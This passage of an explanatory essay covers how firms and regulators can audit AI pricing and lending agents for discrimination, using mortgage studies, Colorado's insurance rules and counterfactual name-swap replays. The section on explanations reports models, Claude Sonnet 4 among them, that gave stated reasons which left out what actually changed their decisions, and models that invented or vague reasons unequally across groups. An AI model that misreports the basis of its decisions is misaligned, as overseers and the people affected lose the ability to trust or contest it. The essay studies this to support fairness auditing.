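In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues ran a check of this kind on American mortgages, including loans from fintech lenders, which rely on algorithms more than on loan officers. They chose loans for which someone other than the lender bears the default risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge lenders for that risk mainly according to the borrower's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the home's value. Two borrowers with the same score and ratio bring the lender the same default risk, so it can't explain a difference in their interest rates.

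The study found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers with the same risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The differences cost them over $450 million a year. In a 2019 working paper, the researchers had put the gap at 0.079 percentage points for loans to buy a home and 0.036 for refinancing, or about $237 and $108 a year on a $300,000 loan.

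The working paper estimated a higher total cost, $765 million a year, and found that fintech lenders' gaps were about 40% smaller than other lenders'. In the published version, their gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The estimates therefore depend on the data and the method, but neither version found that algorithms had removed the gap.

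The interest rate is only one of a mortgage's terms. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called "discount points", to get a lower rate. Suppose a lender offers everyone a $300,000 loan at 6.5%, or at 6.25% for a $3,000 fee. If 60% of one group and 40% of another choose the higher rate, perhaps because they have less cash, the groups' average rates will differ by five basis points even though everyone had the same options.

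Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, had data on rates, points and fees together. They also found gaps in interest rates, but differences in discount points offset them, and there was no gap in total fees. Minority and white borrowers faced the same schedule of rates and points but chose different combinations from it. *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?* calls this the "menu problem" and warns that it can make some tests for discrimination give false results. The question is still disputed, because other economists argue that lenders also offer minority borrowers worse menus.

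A lender that logs every offer can determine whether comparable borrowers among its own customers saw the same combinations of rate and fee. A firm can run the same check on an AI agent that trades price against contract length or warranty. None of the mortgage lenders in the study used an agent that haggles, so the study provides a method for firms that do, but no estimate of what they would find.

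### When the firm doesn't know who belongs to which group

A firm can compare groups only if it knows who is in them, and it often doesn't. US law generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race but requires mortgage lenders to collect that information, which is one reason so many studies of lending discrimination concern mortgages. A broadband provider or a furniture shop would rarely have a reason to ask, and many customers would find the question alarming.

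Colorado's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (Colorado Division of Insurance, 2025) tries to solve this problem for insurers that feed outside consumer data, such as credit histories or shopping habits, into their algorithms. These insurers must have systems to check whether this discriminates unfairly by race, and must correct any discrimination that the required tests reveal. The rule first covered life insurers, and since October 15, 2025 it has also covered car and health insurers, according to the law firm Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

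The tests exist only in a September 2023 draft, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which covers life insurance. Each insurer would estimate applicants' race from their first names, surnames and addresses, then compare premiums per $1,000 of cover, allowing for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If a minority group paid significantly more than white customers, and at least 5% more than the average for all policies, the insurer would have to find out which data caused the difference. A similar test would apply to approval rates, with a threshold of five percentage points.

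To find the cause, the insurer would fit two formulas, one with estimated race and one without. Suppose an extra late payment adds $10 to the premium in the formula without race, and $6 in the formula with it. The $4 difference is the part of the apparent effect that came from the link between late payments and race. The draft treats any such change as unfair discrimination that the insurer has to correct. That seems too strict, because adding almost any related variable to a formula will shift the other numbers slightly. The 5% threshold may be too lenient, since it would ignore a 4% overcharge even if the insurer were certain of it.

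Colorado still had not adopted the tests in June 2026, when its insurance division reissued a bulletin on the subject. So insurers don't yet have to describe such testing in their annual reports, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

One objection to the draft is that it relies on estimating race, which the law firm Debevoise warns in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) would introduce a significant error rate. Errors can make a price gap look smaller than it is. If the true gap between two groups of equal size is €4, and the estimate is right for 80% of each group, the apparent gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × 4 = €2.40.

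Errors can also exaggerate a gap, especially when the firm prices by neighbourhood and the estimate uses neighbourhood to guess each customer's group. In the earlier example of two areas, minority customers paid $6 more than others on average. An estimate that assigned everyone to their area's larger group would show a gap of $10, because everyone in the first area paid $50 and everyone in the second paid $40.

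A firm could instead invite a sample of customers to state their race or disability to an independent auditor, who would match the answers to the logs and return only averages. People who answer may differ from those who don't, but the firm's agent would never see these answers.

### Replaying a conversation with one cue changed

In a replay, the firm takes a logged conversation, changes the customer's name from Claire to Latoya, and runs it again with the same model, prompt and mandate. This requires no data on customers' groups, because the auditor chooses the cue, in this case the name. The firm also reruns the original conversation to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. A difference between the two versions counts as a deviation if it is larger than that variation.

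Conversations are hard to replay because each message responds to the one before. If the agent offers Latoya €52 where it offered Claire €50, Claire's next logged message may no longer make sense. The auditor can replay one turn at a time, keeping the rest of the log fixed and comparing only the agent's next offer. This understates differences that build up over a conversation, because the fixed part contains the agent's earlier reactions to Claire. Starting again from the first message avoids that problem but requires a script or another model to play the customer.

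Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, used a simpler version of this method on 3,000 real contact centre transcripts. They tested 18 language models that judged the human staff on the calls, for example on whether the employee had greeted the customer, but did not set terms for customers. The researchers changed one cue at a time across 13 categories, including the employee's name, religion, seniority and politeness. They also added information from outside the call, such as earlier performance scores. Another model checked that each edit had kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded edits that repeatedly failed this check.

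Between 5.4% and 13.0% of yes-or-no verdicts changed, depending on the model. Information about past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of verdicts, and telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. The percentages are weak evidence about prices, but the result suggests which cues to test in a pricing agent. A note from an earlier chat, such as "always pushes for a discount", may affect the agent more than a name does.

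An auditor has to count how many reversed decisions favour each name, because the share of decisions that change does not show who gains. Suppose an agent decides whether to grant 1,000 customers a discount, and switching the name between Claire and Latoya reverses 100 decisions. If 50 reversals favour Claire and 50 favour Latoya, the agent is erratic but favours neither. If 90 favour Claire, it is biased towards her. For prices, the auditor has to record the average difference, counting which name was charged more, as well as the typical size of the difference.

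An edit can also change more than the auditor intended. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models propose cues that might affect decisions and rewrite applications to add or remove each one. A quality check dropped 42% of the proposed cues because the rewrites had changed something else. A more formal version of a customer's message, for instance, might also make her sound less urgent. If the agent then charges her less, the auditor can't tell which change was responsible.

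### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the agent why it charged Dev €48 would be much easier, but a model's explanation may not mention what changed its decision, as Karvonen and Marks found in hiring.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such unmentioned factors systematically. They had seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, explain their reasoning and then decide on job applicants, university applicants and 2,500 invented loan applications. They counted a factor as hidden if changing it significantly shifted the decisions and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

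Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as too high. In the approval, it treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Over all the applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the result. Google's two Gemma models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, also without citing the tone. A pricing agent might similarly treat customers who type casually worse, though the study didn't involve bargaining.

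The stated reasons can also be unequal. Agarwal and colleagues tested four models on 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications. One version in each pair was a real American application from an area with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The other kept the applicant's finances the same but changed the area to a mostly white one nearby with a similar average income. Three of the four models rejected the minority-area version significantly more often.

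The fourth model, Mistral-7B, rejected both versions about equally often but gave different reasons. When it rejected both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area ones. An applicant can't learn from "Other" what to fix. A finance-specialized model cited credit history more often for minority areas in several states, although the prompts contained no credit history. Telling the models to be fair widened the gap in the use of "Other" overall.

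All four models were small and openly available, and they had less information than a real lender would, which may have made the neighbourhood more influential. Still, the study shows why an auditor should compare reasons as well as outcomes. An explanation is reliable only where fixed software sets the price. If a formula took €7 off because Dev asked, the log can show that calculation.

### Who can demand the records or an explanation

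A firm may run all these checks and tell nobody. Disclosure rules limit what it can keep secret, while the 2026 state bans limit the prices themselves.

When an algorithm sets a price using a customer's personal data, New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires a notice beside the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The firm doesn't have to say which data it used or whether they raised the price. An agent's offer in a chat would probably need the notice too if the agent based it on the customer's data. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can demand documents in an investigation, but the customer gets only the notice.

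On August 19, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, published a *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*. Under the proposal, if a price depends on customers' personal data and they reasonably expect it not to, the firm should disclose that it does, on what basis, and what types of data it used. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. The FTC voted 2–0 to invite public comments for 30 days after official publication, and the statement was still a draft at the end of August. Even a final version would create no new law, so the FTC would have to prove in each case that a firm had broken an existing one.

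The draft doesn't mention negotiated prices. It contrasts ordinary shops, where people expect everyone to pay the price on the shelf, with insurance and credit, where prices have to reflect the individual's risk. Someone who clicks a "Negotiate Price" button can't expect to pay what everyone else pays, but she may reasonably expect the price to depend on what she types and not on what the firm has found out about her income. If she does, a firm that uses her income to set the price would have to tell her. In a similar case, which the FTC gives as an example of possible deception, a customer believes that her past purchases earned her a discount when the firm has raised the price because of her disposable income.

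Since 2022, EU consumer law has required sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalized the price in a contract made online or by phone. Like New York's law, it does not require details. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people more rights when a machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. They can contest the decision, ask for a human to review it, and get meaningful information about the logic. A difference of a few euros in the price of a mattress probably doesn't qualify.

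A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of how the system had actually used their data, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough. The court suggested that the explanation could say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which a replay with one cue changed can help to show. If a firm objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must see the information and weigh the customer's interest against the firm's.

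European customers can also ask for a copy of their own data, which in Dev's case would include his chat with the agent. But Dev's complaint depends on what Ana paid, and he has no right to her records. Individual access rights therefore help less with comparative complaints than with errors in someone's own file. A regulator, a court or an independent auditor can look at both customers' records.

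### What should follow a finding

If a deal broke the written rules, the firm knows who lost and how much. Dev should have paid €42, so after a year the provider owes him €72. A gap between groups is harder to repair. Suppose the provider finds that women paid an unexplained €2 a month more than men on average. Some women lost €10 and others nothing, and the provider can't tell exactly which. It can refund €2 a month to every woman it compared, or rerun each deal under corrected rules and refund the difference. A refund doesn't help customers who left because the price was too high, but the provider could offer them the corrected terms.

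American regulators already use refunds in pricing cases. The FTC lists settlements of $60 million with Instacart in December 2025 and $10 million with the ticket seller StubHub in April 2026. Both cases concerned deception, and the Instacart case was separate from the company's price tests. Neither settlement required the company to compensate people for paying more than comparable customers.

Refunds don't help future customers, so the firm also has to change the agent's mandate. If the agent reacted to postcodes, the firm can stop showing them to it. If it gave different discounts to people who asked in the same way, the firm can set a fixed discount. Adding a sentence about fairness to the prompt is the easiest change, but it was unreliable in both the contact-centre and the mortgage tests. The firm should then repeat the check that found the problem, using new conversations. Colorado's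 draft would require insurers to show by further testing that their correction had worked.

Suspension makes sense when the firm can't find the cause, or when waiting could seriously harm someone. A shop can switch off haggling and return to posted prices within minutes. A debt collector can't simply stop offering repayment plans, but it can give everyone in the same position the same plan while it investigates. For insurers, the Colorado Division of Insurance's draft mentions civil penalties, orders to stop and loss of licence.

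Firms have a financial reason not to look for unfair differences, because they may have to pay for any they find. Regulators can weaken that incentive by requiring regular checks, as Colorado intends to, and by penalizing a firm less for a problem that it found, reported and repaired itself.
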